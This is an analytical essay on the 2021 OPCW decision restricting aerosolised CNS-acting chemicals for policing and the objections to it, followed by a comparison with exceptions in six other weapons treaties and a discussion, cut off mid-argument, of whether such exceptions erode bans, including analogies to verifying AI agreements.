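The main rule, in paragraph 1, is that spraying people with CNS-acting chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The paragraph does not use the word "ban", but it has that effect because the general purpose criterion makes a weapon of any toxic chemical whose holder has no permitted purpose for it. Spraying fentanyl on hostage-takers is not law enforcement under this rule, and no other permitted purpose fits, so fentanyl intended for that use is a chemical weapon. Article I therefore forbids a state to develop,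 produce or stockpile it for that use, even though paragraph 1 mentions only the use.

The Conference noted in paragraph 2 that the decision does not address other permitted purposes. Hospitals can still use anaesthetics, vets can sedate animals, and companies can develop inhaled drugs.

In paragraph 3, the Conference asked for the Scientific Advisory Board to keep reviewing the field and to report at least once for every Review Conference, because the understanding rests on "the current state of scientific and technological progress". The sponsors' *Joint Statement* (2020) by OPCW States Parties did not deny that technology might advance. Tying the understanding to current science made the decision easier to defend on the evidence, but it also allows a state that claims to have found a drug with a very wide safety margin to argue that the reason for the rule no longer applies.

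Under paragraph 4, munitions and devices "specifically designed to cause death or other harm" by releasing such chemicals count as chemical weapons. The sponsors added this provision two days before the Council voted. Walker-Nederkoorn told the Council that it met a long-standing Swiss concern about military use. Without it, a government might have inferred that a decision about police use left armies free to use these chemicals.

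The sponsors also narrowed the wording of paragraph 4 between March and December. The version the Council recommended, as published by the OPCW, referred to devices that release "toxic chemicals" in general. Read literally, that wording could have included an ordinary police tear gas grenade. The OPCW's final text refers to toxic chemicals "specified in subparagraph 1(a) of Article II", which excludes chemicals a state holds for a permitted purpose.

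Paragraph 5 takes note of the director-general's report on costs. The sponsors said the OPCW could do any extra work with its existing resources.

### Why the decision targets aerosols

A drug that is reasonably safe under controlled conditions in an operating theatre can be deadly as an aerosol in a crowded hall. OPCW (2021) made this point about fentanyl when it announced the decision. The rule therefore restricts aerosol delivery.

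A list of banned chemicals would have been easier to check, but a government could have evaded it by using a fentanyl variant not yet listed. Listing medicines as potential weapons might also have alarmed drug companies and the countries that import their products. The sponsors said they were not proposing to add any chemicals to the treaty's Schedules.

The decision covers a chemical only if it is delivered as an aerosol and acts mainly on the central nervous system. Police also use tear gas as an aerosol, so the second condition is needed to keep ordinary tear gas outside the decision. But nobody has defined what counts as acting mainly on the central nervous system.

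### The objection that nobody knows which chemicals are covered

Before the Council vote, Russia's ambassador asked whether anyone could say which chemicals the draft covered, or even roughly how many, and called it "a pig in a poke" (Shulgin, 2021, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). Russia's written paper argued that every chemical that affects the senses also involves the central nervous system, because nerves carry signals from the rest of the body to the brain. Russia also argued that, without a definition, each state would interpret the rule for itself and could accuse others of violating it, which might lead to sanctions.

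The physiological argument is weak. CS irritates the eyes and airways, and although the brain registers the pain, the drug does not act mainly on the brain. The preamble draws this distinction. The broader complaint has more merit, and some strong supporters of the decision share it. Crowley and Dando (2024), in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, a submission to the OPCW, wrote that the decision neither defines the phrase nor indicates the range of chemicals it covers. They recommended an indicative list, which would give examples without implying that all other chemicals are allowed.

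Iran (2021) made this objection more precisely, arguing that the sponsors had wrongly assumed that every CNS-acting chemical has a low safety margin as an aerosol. It accepted that fentanyls might, but said that benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives, have high margins, and that one of them, flunitrazepam, is less toxic than CS.

Iran was right that these chemicals vary. The Scientific Advisory Board had written that they "can" have a very low safety margin, whereas the decision covers all of them. But Iran gave no figures for any benzodiazepine used as an aerosol, and a sedative that is safe as a tablet may be much less safe when someone releases enough of it to disable a whole room within minutes. Iran also had a stake in the decision, since the United States had accused Iranian military universities of studying sedatives as weapons.

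Russia also warned that the decision would disrupt medicine and trade. Shulgin predicted that ordinary drugs would become "dual-purpose goods" that need export licences, and asked whether a hospital device that gives patients an aerosol painkiller would count as a chemical weapon. It would not, because treating a patient is a permitted purpose and the device is not designed to harm anyone. The sponsors replied that the decision would not affect trade, routine declarations or inspections.

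### The objection that the decision was an amendment in disguise

Russia and Iran argued that the decision changed the CWC and so had to follow the amendment procedure. Iran relied on the wider reading of Article II(9)(d), under which police may use more than riot control agents if the types and quantities are suitable. In Iran's view, the decision added a condition that the drafters had left out. Russia argued that each state defines law enforcement under its own laws, so police methods are a "sovereign and strictly internal affair".

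The sponsors answered that the decision created no new obligation and only spelled out how the existing rules apply. Their reply is reasonable if one starts from the words "types and quantities", since a chemical that is likely to kill many of the people the police are trying to rescue is arguably the wrong type for law enforcement. This argument can support the decision even if police may use chemicals other than tear gas. Russia's argument about sovereignty goes too far, because it would let any government permit any chemical outside Schedule 1 by changing its own police law.

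Supporters were not entirely consistent. South Korea's delegate told the Conference that the decision created no obligations, but the U.S. State Department said, according to the Lokmat Times, that the vote had effectively ended an exemption. If the treaty had always excluded this use, there was no exemption to end, and the gas used in the Moscow theatre was a chemical weapon. The sponsors avoided that conclusion by saying that they did not aim "to reconsider past activities".

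Russia also contradicted itself in its paper. It argued that Western research on incapacitants for police conflicted with the CWC, because incapacitating chemicals fall under the definition of chemical weapons, and it praised Germany and Switzerland for limiting their police to riot control agents. Yet it defended the option of using inhaled chemicals against terrorists and referred to a view that nothing else disables people quickly and reversibly. Shulgin suggested that the treaty already names the substances that count as chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard, but its general purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals too.

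Russia's most serious argument against the decision concerns counter-terrorism, where the decision has a real drawback. If another group seized a theatre and wired it with explosives, a government that follows the decision could not use the method Russia used in 2002. The sponsors did not offer a replacement. They argued that the method was unsafe, and the death toll in Moscow supports them, although better medical care would probably have reduced it.

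### The objection that an understanding needs consensus

Russia argued that states cannot have an "understanding" unless they all agree. Rathore made the same point for Pakistan and described voting on such a text as "a bizarre contradiction". Pakistan had supported action on these chemicals since 2008 and still did, but it abstained because it thought that more time for technical talks could have persuaded other states, and that forced decisions would reduce support for the OPCW.

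More time probably would not have persuaded Russia, which had opposed the initiative throughout and had proposed a route that gave it a veto, but it might have persuaded some of the 33 states that abstained. According to Quinn, several states abstained on the votes at that Conference because of the lack of consensus, so the abstentions do not show that 33 governments wanted to keep the option of spraying sedatives on people.

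Both sides claimed to be protecting the treaty. Walker-Nederkoorn said the decision was needed to keep the norm against toxic chemicals from weakening. In his explanation of Russia's vote, Shulgin (2021) called the decision the latest attempt at "eroding the framework" of the CWC and warned of a slippery slope. But the Swiss feared what police and soldiers might do under the exception, while Russia objected to a majority changing how members make rules.

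### What the decision means for states that voted against it

China, Iran, Russia and Syria rejected the draft in their *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) on 29 November 2021, two days before the vote. As quoted by Crowley and Dando, the four states called the decision "an ultra vires act" (one beyond the legal powers of the body that took it) and said it could have no legal effect on their rights and obligations.

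The claim that the Conference lacked the power to take this decision is doubtful, since Article VIII lets it decide any question within the scope of the CWC, which seems to include what the treaty permits. But the CWC does not expressly say that an interpretation adopted by majority binds the minority.

General treaty law gives the objectors some support. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Iran cited, requires interpreters to take into account any later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means. A majority vote over clear objections is hard to call such an agreement. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in 2014, in Australia's whaling case against Japan. It refused to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as an agreed interpretation because many of them lacked the support of all members and, in particular, of Japan.

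The 2021 vote alone probably did not bind Russia, China or Iran to the majority's reading of Article II, but all three remain bound by the article itself. If the majority's reading is correct, they may not stockpile fentanyl aerosols for their police, and this was already true before the vote. A court would have to reach that conclusion from the treaty's text and purpose, using the vote as evidence of how 85 parties understand the treaty.

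The OPCW's bodies are more likely than a court to have to decide the question. If inspectors found grenades filled with a sedative, the Council could apply the 2021 decision and find a violation by a two-thirds majority, even if the accused state rejected the decision. A state that voted in favour would also find it very awkward to defend such a weapon later.

### What the decision leaves open

**Other methods of delivery.** The decision does not cover darts or breakable projectiles that deliver a sedative to one person, the kind of weapon that Chinese companies advertised for police. According to Crowley and Dando, the Scientific Advisory Board noted that the decision also does not cover CNS-acting chemicals in gas form. This gap is strange because a gas spreads through a room as an aerosol does and is just as hard to dose. A government could exploit the wording by looking for a drug that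 evaporates easily.

A weapon that mainly affected the heart or the muscles would fall outside paragraph 1 of the decision, even if it was more dangerous than fentanyl. That exclusion would not make the weapon lawful, because the general rule on types and quantities would still apply, but states would return to the argument they had before 2021.

Crowley and Dando also worried about general-purpose equipment, such as air blowers, because paragraph 4 covers only devices specifically designed to do harm. This gap seems less important, because a state that pumped a sedative aerosol into a building through ordinary fans would still be using the chemical for a purpose that paragraph 1 excludes. The chemical would therefore be a weapon even if the fans were not.

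**Research.** The CWC forbids developing chemical weapons, but that prohibition does not mention research. Crowley and Dando read the ban on development as covering associated research by implication, and urged states to end work on such aerosol weapons. But it is hard to tell which research is work on these weapons, as the Czech studies on immobilising monkeys show, and paragraph 2 of the decision does not restrict medical research.

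**Riot control agents.** The decision does not change the rules on tear gas or define a "method of warfare", so it does not directly affect the use of CS grenades in Ukraine. States have also not agreed on a list of riot control agents. Russia says the Scientific Advisory Board found in 2014 that only 17 of 59 chemicals declared as riot control agents met the treaty's definition, and it wants the OPCW to approve a list of those 17. An approved list could stop a government from passing off a stronger chemical as tear gas, but it would also be a step towards the list-based approach that Russia prefers to the general purpose criterion.

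The decision does not extend the duty to declare beyond riot control agents. Before the Second Review Conference in 2008, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation had proposed that states declare the types and quantities of all the toxic chemicals they hold for law enforcement. The sponsors of the 2021 decision instead promised that it would not affect routine declarations or inspections. That promise probably made the text easier to accept, but it left outsiders with no better way to find a hidden stock. Crowley and Dando argue that states must declare and destroy any munitions that paragraph 4 covers, but a state that rejects the decision is unlikely to do so.

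### Developments since the vote

The scientific review has gone ahead, but states have done little to put the decision into practice. In its report for the Fifth Review Conference in May 2023, the Scientific Advisory Board recommended a temporary working group on CNS-acting chemicals. In November 2024 Crowley and Dando were still asking the director-general to create one, and they found no dedicated process for carrying out the decision. They also wrote that only a small number of countries appeared to possess or use such weapons, and that Moscow was still the only well-documented case of their use in a large anti-terrorist operation. The lack of further cases is good news, but it is little evidence of the decision's effect, because there had been no comparable case between 2002 and 2021 either.

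The dispute over voting continues. In November 2025 China told the Conference that politicisation and division were challenging the tradition of consensus, according to Xinhua's *China calls for multilateralism in ban on chemical weapons* (2025). At the same session the Russian Federation (2025) again asked for approval of the 17 riot control agents and said the other 42 chemicals were toxic and could cause deaths.

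The allegations against Iran may become the first real test of the decision. If Iran has the fentanyl munitions that Israel described to the OPCW in July 2025, and they release their contents as an aerosol, they are what the Conference had in mind in paragraphs 1 and 4. Iran could repeat that the decision does not bind it, but it would have more trouble defending the choice of drug, because it said in 2021 that fentanyls might have a low safety margin.

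## Exceptions for defence, research and policing in other weapons treaties

The CWC's exception for law enforcement has no cap on quantity and requires declarations only for riot control agents. Other weapons treaties also have exceptions for defence, research or policing, several of which have caused much less trouble. The six below differ in what they allow, how much they allow, who checks compliance, and what happened afterwards.

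### Defensive research under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins according to their purpose, much as the CWC bans chemicals. Under Article I, states may develop, produce, stockpile or keep them only if "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" can justify the types and amounts. Prophylactic purposes are ones that prevent disease, such as making vaccines. The treaty needed such an exception because a laboratory cannot test an anthrax vaccine properly without some anthrax.

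The BWC sets no numerical limit on how much of an agent a state may keep. Such a limit would also be less useful than it is for chemicals, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial. The treaty also has no inspectors. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations, but nobody verifies them. Negotiators spent six years on a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and inspections. The United States rejected it in the summer of 2001, partly because inspectors might have exposed classified research, as Tucker reported in *Biological Threat Assessment*.

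Some of that research soon became public anyway. On 4 September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects in "threat assessment", which here meant recreating parts of an offensive programme to learn how to defend against one:

- In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a genetically modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had developed, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.
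- In Project Clear Vision, a CIA contractor set out to rebuild a Soviet-designed bomblet and test how it spread its contents.
- In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency tried to build a mock weapons plant from off-the-shelf equipment, to see whether it could mass-produce a stand-in for anthrax bacteria.

The Bush administration argued that all three were lawful because their intent was defensive. The argument is good for Jefferson, since the strain already existed and the question was about a vaccine. Bacchus did not need a dangerous pathogen.

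Clear Vision is harder to defend. The second part of Article I bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Several legal scholars argued that this part has no exception for protective work, so a state may not build a biological bomb even to study it. Otherwise, a state could assemble every component of a weapon and call it defensive research, and nobody could judge whether it was complying. This reading seems the stronger one, because the replica was useful precisely because it would work like a bomblet designed for war. A defender can still answer that the CIA wanted the replica only for tests, and so not "for hostile purposes". No treaty body has ruled on the question.

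The secret projects also went beyond American policy. White House guidelines from 1975 authorised studies of vulnerability, but not the creation of new pathogens or weapons techniques. According to Tucker, officials did not tell Congress that they had exceeded those limits, and the National Security Council staff did not fully know about some of the work. The United States also left the projects out of its annual declarations, which it had long presented as a model for other countries. Tucker thought Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation for doing the same work in secret.

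The case for threat assessment is serious. Officials said it would shorten the time between discovering a new danger and developing a vaccine or drug. Colonel Gerald Parker, who ran a threat-analysis office at the Department of Homeland Security, said his programme would not enhance pathogens for "what-if" studies but might have to test a danger that validated information had revealed.

Tucker expected the work to backfire because rivals, unable to see intent, would respond to capability and might start similar research that drifts into offence. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* similarly concluded that such projects make biological attacks more likely by undermining the norm against deliberately causing disease. Both predictions are plausible, but no state is publicly known to have started a weapons programme because of the three American projects,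 so this is only a possible case of erosion.

Tucker also worried about insiders, and suspected that one had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in autumn 2001. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the army's main biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the anthrax came from permitted research, so the exception contributed to the attack even though no government was stretching the treaty.

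The Soviet Union did something far worse, but it violated the ban outright rather than eroding it. After signing the BWC in 1972, it expanded a secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. No reading of "protective purposes" covers producing anthrax by the tonne for use in weapons, and Soviet officials denied that the programme existed rather than claim the exception allowed it. The exception helped them only as cover, because a country with a vaccine industry can say that its fermenters are for making vaccines. Inspections might have stopped the programme, but tighter wording would not have.

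### A tonne of nerve agent for protective research

Armies need to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes against real chemical agents. The CWC's verification annex therefore lets states have Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Unlike the BWC, it sets a numerical limit: a state may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

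Each state may run a single small facility, where most production has to take place and no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Sites doing medical, pharmaceutical or other research may also make up to 10 kilograms a year each, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams for such research does not have to declare it. This exemption does not cover protective work, so a defence laboratory has less freedom than a university. That makes sense because a weapons programme would be more likely to hide in a defence laboratory.

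States declare each year what their larger facilities made, used and stored, and what they plan to make. OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations against the equipment and stocks. A state may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and both must normally notify the OPCW 30 days in advance.

A tonne is very little by military standards. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the treaty. The cap therefore protects against a stockpile large enough for war, but it does little to prevent smaller attacks, because a tonne of nerve agent is far more than an assassin or a terrorist group would need.

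No state is publicly known to have used this allowance to build up a stock of weapons. This is encouraging, but the detailed declarations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. The one-tonne limit also applies only to chemicals listed in Schedule 1. Novichok nerve agents were not added until June 2020, more than two years after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury, although the general purpose criterion already covered them. A state that hides its stock, as Syria did, is not relying on the allowance.

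### Mines kept for training

The Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, bans antipersonnel mines. Article 3 lets members keep some to develop and teach ways of finding, clearing and destroying mines, but no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Many negotiators understood this to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands, but the treaty sets no figure. Members report their own holdings each year, and no inspectors check the numbers.

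Even so, the stocks have shrunk. The figures for 2020 come from an Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention document (2020). Those for 2021 and for the first declarations come from Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained*, a fact sheet by campaigners who track the treaty. The last total is the sum of the national figures in ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). It is a range because the figures for the three largest holders are not exact.

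| Date | States keeping mines | Mines kept |
|---|---|---|
| First declarations, in various years | 88 | 1,177,703 |
| June 2020 | 66 | 153,731 |
| June 2021 | 64 | 143,160 |
| 2025 report | 62 | Roughly 110,000 to 115,000 |

Members have got rid of about nine-tenths of the mines they first kept. Some cuts were abrupt. Algeria reported 15,030 mines every year from 2005 to 2008 and then 6,000 in 2009, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Mines reported retained (since the First Review Conference)* (2012). Turkey once kept 15,100 and now keeps 5,719. A drop of that size suggests the earlier number was well above the minimum necessary.

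Finland has kept most of its mines, going from 16,500 to a little over 15,000. Other states keep mines but apparently don't use them. Around 2012, Landmine Monitor's *Mines Retained for Training Article 3* counted nine members that had never reported using up any mines for a permitted purpose. The count was seven in 2021 and four in 2025. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) warns that keeping mines for years without using them could amount to stockpiling, which the treaty forbids. In 2020 the convention's officials also named 17 states that had not updated their figures for years, including Togo, whose last report dated from 2004.

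One hundred members keep no mines, including 45 that used to stockpile or retain some. Perhaps they train with dummies or rely on other countries' deminers. In any case, few armies seem to need thousands of live mines for training.

The serious damage to the Ottawa Treaty came from withdrawals rather than from its exception for training mines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, and Poland's exit, the last, took effect on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, from the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), attributes Finland's change of mind above all to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war in Ukraine. Finland now plans to acquire a million mines (Overton, *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026). Its training stock would supply about 1.5% of that, so the exception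 did very little to help Finland rearm.

Missed deadlines also left far more mines in existence than the training exception in Article 3 did. Ukraine and Greece together still had 3.6 million mines that they should have destroyed years ago, roughly 30 times as many as all members kept for training. Recent mine use and casualties did not depend on the exception either. ICBL-CMC found increasing signs that Ukraine has used antipersonnel mines against Russian forces, which have used at least 13 types. Landmines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, the most since 2020, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use and production.

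The treaty also leaves out mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, because it bans only those that the victim sets off. This gap may matter more on the battlefield. Some models, such as the Russian MON-50, work either way. They are illegal when rigged with a tripwire but lawful when a soldier triggers them, so an inspector who found one in a depot could not tell how its owner meant to use it.

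### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release trapped gas. Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, promised members without nuclear weapons a share in the benefits of peaceful explosions, at low cost and under international observation. But Article II forbade those members to make or acquire "nuclear explosive devices" for any purpose, so a nuclear power would have had to bring the device and keep control of it.

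The drafters limited the exception by both purpose and actor because a device that digs a harbour can also destroy a city. The NPT put no limit on the number or size of explosions. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each explosion to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and to have observers for some of the larger projects. The International Atomic Energy Agency was supposed to arrange explosions for other countries, but no country ever received one under Article V.

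The two superpowers tried the technique at home. The United States carried out 27 such tests between 1961 and 1973, then gave up, partly because of cost and radioactive contamination. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 explosions, the last in 1988. It used them to map rock layers, create underground storage and put out burning gas wells. So the exception was not simply a pretext, though the benefits were much smaller than its supporters had hoped.

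India never joined the NPT. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device underground at Pokhran and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied on the condition that India use it only for peaceful purposes. Canada had warned India that it would not accept a nuclear explosion as peaceful, but India relied on a broader meaning of the word, which the NPT itself had helped make respectable. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, a leader of the Indian project, said that the test had been a bomb and was "not all that peaceful". India openly tested weapons the following year.

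India had not joined the treaty, so its test did not breach it. But India relied on a loose reading of its promise to Canada, and the case is a good example of how a permitted purpose can cover a step towards a forbidden weapon. It is less clear that being able to call the test peaceful caused India to carry it out. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a bomb two years later, so India had strong reasons to want one anyway. Calling the test peaceful probably reduced the diplomatic damage. Brazil and Argentina also insisted for years on a right to peaceful explosions. They gave it up in a joint agreement in 1991, which noted that no technical distinction between peaceful and military devices was then possible.

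The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 dropped the exception for peaceful nuclear explosions. Its first article bans every nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion". China wanted peaceful explosions to remain permitted but gave way in the last months of negotiation, in return for a clause that lets a review conference reconsider them. Allowing one would require a consensus decision and then an amendment that ruled out any military benefit, so a single state can block the change.

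That treaty has not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several have refused. But NPT members agreed in 2000 to read Article V in light of it, and no country now runs a programme of peaceful nuclear explosions. The exception was fairly easy to remove because hardly anyone still wanted to use it. Supporters of the 2021 decision on CNS-acting chemicals had a harder task, because Russia still valued the option they were trying to remove.

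### Expanding bullets

In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed to stop using bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, because of the terrible wounds they caused. Their declaration applies only to war, so it needs no explicit exception for policing. Police forces use such bullets widely, including in New York, France and several Swiss cantons, as Longuet noted in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016). Police may hold any number of these bullets, and no international body inspects their stocks. Wounds or captured ammunition may reveal an army's violations, and the International Criminal Court can prosecute some of them.

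Police prefer expanding bullets because they tend to stop an attacker quickly and are less likely to pass through the body and hit a bystander. But critics find it backwards that a state may shoot its own citizens with a bullet too cruel for enemy soldiers. The International Court of Justice wrote in 1949 that considerations of humanity are "even more exacting in peace than in war".

One of Longuet's two arguments for the split is that police usually fire cartridges with less energy than those of military rifles. A typical 8-gram pistol bullet at 360 metres per second carries about 520 joules of kinetic energy, while a typical 9.5-gram rifle bullet at 830 metres per second carries about 3,300. An expanding bullet from a police pistol therefore tends to do less damage than the rifle bullets that delegates at the 1899 conference had in mind. This argument is weaker where police carry rifles.

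His other argument is that police and soldiers follow different rules for opening fire. A police officer may generally shoot to kill only when it is necessary to protect life, and has to consider each shot, whereas a soldier may shoot enemy combatants simply because they are combatants. An army would therefore use the same bullets against many more people, with less justification for each wound.

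The ban on expanding bullets has lasted more than a century, and the Red Cross study of customary law treats it as binding in both international and civil wars. But police use has given the United States an argument against it. The U.S. Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* (2015) cites wide police use of these bullets as evidence that states do not regard them as inherently inhumane. American officials made the same argument for tear gas in Vietnam in 1965, noting that police around the world used it. The United States never joined the 1899 declaration, and its army has since bought hollow-point rounds for its new pistol.

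Critics of exceptions fear this kind of borrowing from police to military use, but it has not spread far. Most armies still use full metal jacket bullets, which penetrate cover better and work more reliably in automatic weapons, so they lose little by obeying the rule. The rule might have been harder to keep if expanding bullets had offered a large advantage in battle.

### Lasers that blind by accident

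In 1995 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol on blinding lasers, before any army had used them as regular weapons. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) reports that opponents had called the weapons abhorrent and warned that they would endanger civilians and spread to irresponsible users. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions.

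Article 3 of the protocol does not cover blindness that occurs as an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Without this exception, armies would have had to reconsider the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, since these can also injure eyes. The exception does not limit the number or power of lasers, but Article 2 requires armies to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, such as training their soldiers.

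The protocol's weak point is the word "designed". An engineer could build a powerful laser to disable gun sights, knowing that it would blind the person looking through them, and say that the sights were the target. The protocol has no inspectors to examine the plans. It also does not ban developing, producing or possessing blinding lasers.

So far the exception has caused little trouble. China advertised a portable laser for damaging eyes in 1995 but reportedly stopped making it a few years later. The United States cancelled a rifle-mounted laser around the time of the vote. No army is known to have used banned blinding lasers on a large scale since. Human Rights Watch regards the protocol as a success, noting that medical lasers and military lasers aimed at equipment remain in use despite fears that a ban would interfere with them.

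That record is good, but armies have had little reason to exploit the wording because guns and shells already do most of what a blinding laser could do. The exception may matter more now that several countries are deploying lasers to shoot down drones. A reflected beam from one of these lasers could blind someone on the ground, and under Article 3 that would not breach the prohibition if the blinding was incidental.

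### The six compared

| Exception | What it allows | How much | Who checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defence | Germs and toxins for protective and peaceful purposes | No number | Nobody; states exchange declarations | Disputed American projects, with no proven effect on other states |
| Protective chemical research | Schedule 1 chemicals | One tonne per state | OPCW inspectors | No publicly known abuse |
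| Training with mines | Live antipersonnel mines | The minimum necessary | Nobody; states report each year | Stocks fell by about nine-tenths |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Explosions carried out by nuclear powers | No limit in the NPT | International observers, never needed | India borrowed the label; the test ban dropped the exception |
| Expanding bullets | Police use | No limit | Nobody | Largely held, despite American pressure |
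| Incidental blinding | Lasers not designed to blind | No limit, but precautions required | Nobody | Held, with little temptation to abuse it |

On a fairly harsh count, two of the six exceptions, biological defence and peaceful nuclear explosions, caused serious trouble. Six cases are too few to estimate how often exceptions go wrong in general. Even if they had been drawn at random, a 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 4% to 78%. They are also not a random sample, because all six are well known and documented, and an exception that causes a scandal leaves more documents than one that works quietly. The count also depends on judgement, since a reader who thinks the three American projects were lawful would put the number at one.

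Even a few cases can disprove a general claim. Police have used expanding bullets for decades while most armies obeyed the ban, so an exception does not always destroy the rule. India's test shows that a permitted purpose is not always harmless, even when the treaty also bans the weapon.

The comparison also suggests that exceptions are riskier when the permitted thing is almost the same as the forbidden one and has no numerical limit, as in both of the troubled cases. The chemical allowance also covers real warfare agents, but it has a cap and inspectors. That is a reason to think caps and inspections help, though six cases are too few to separate their effect from that of how much states wanted the weapons. The bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers had neither caps nor inspections and mostly held, probably because armies did not want the weapons very much.

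## The argument that exceptions erode bans, premise by premise

The claim that exceptions weaken bans depends on an account of how the damage happens, as well as on counts of past cases. The account has five premises:

1. An exception for a purpose depends on what a state intends, which outsiders cannot see.
2. Permitted work builds much of the capability that forbidden work needs.
3. Some states gain by using the room that the exception leaves.
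4. No body settles disputes about the exception quickly.
5. Practice that nobody challenges changes what states take the rule to mean.

If all five premises hold, a ban can weaken even though no state has openly broken or left it. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of holding for a given ban, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The real figure is probably higher because the premises are connected. For example, a dispute is harder to settle when it is about hidden intentions.

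### Outsiders cannot see what a state intends

Two tear gas grenades may differ only in who will throw them and at whom. How much this matters for a ban depends on the technology. In a 2023 theory, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe dual-use technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to see more to catch a violation when the uses look alike, and an inspection is more likely to reveal unrelated military or commercial secrets when the technology is widely used.

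Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies and found roughly this pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Best prospects for arms control, as with long-range missiles after about 1970 | Moderate prospects, with little or restricted inspection, as with warships |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | Moderate prospects, with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear material | Worst prospects, as with drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons |

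A technology can move between these groups. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while space rockets still used open pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections to tell them apart.

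Vaynman and Volpe class military and civilian uses of chemicals as hard to tell apart, and say chemicals have a narrow role in armed forces and a very large one in industry. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of cooperation in labour markets and AI governance, describes the uses as partly separable, because industrial chemicals differ from weaponised agents. Each description fits some chemicals. Sarin has almost no civilian use, whereas chlorine and fentanyl have large ones. Policing makes the uses harder to tell apart, because the permitted use and the forbidden use both consist of disabling people.

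But intentions often leave physical traces, and drafters can base rules on them. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from their different warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The method worked because the treaty banned a type of missile. No detector could have shown what Moscow meant to do with an SS-25. The premise is therefore sound for exceptions that depend on purpose alone, but much weaker where drafters have also specified a type, quantity or place.

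Researchers disagree about whether AI offers anything similar to measure. Fujimoto and Benz think it does not yet, because nobody can examine an AI system and reliably predict the harm it might do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a more hopeful view, that verification could be manageable if it focuses on physical inputs such as chips. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Vaynman and Volpe's theory to AI, predicts that control of AI in general will fail but that a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, has better prospects. Developing superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which outsiders could see, and no economy would yet depend on it.

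### Permitted work builds the forbidden capability

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Inspectors can watch the plant, but the country still learns how to enrich uranium.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem, in which the two leading AI powers agree to stop improving their most advanced systems but keep adding computing power, which the agreement permits. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, although the gap between their systems has not changed. The other country therefore has less time to respond, and deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring. Once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens after 18.9 months in the main example, the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits for one of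 the parties.

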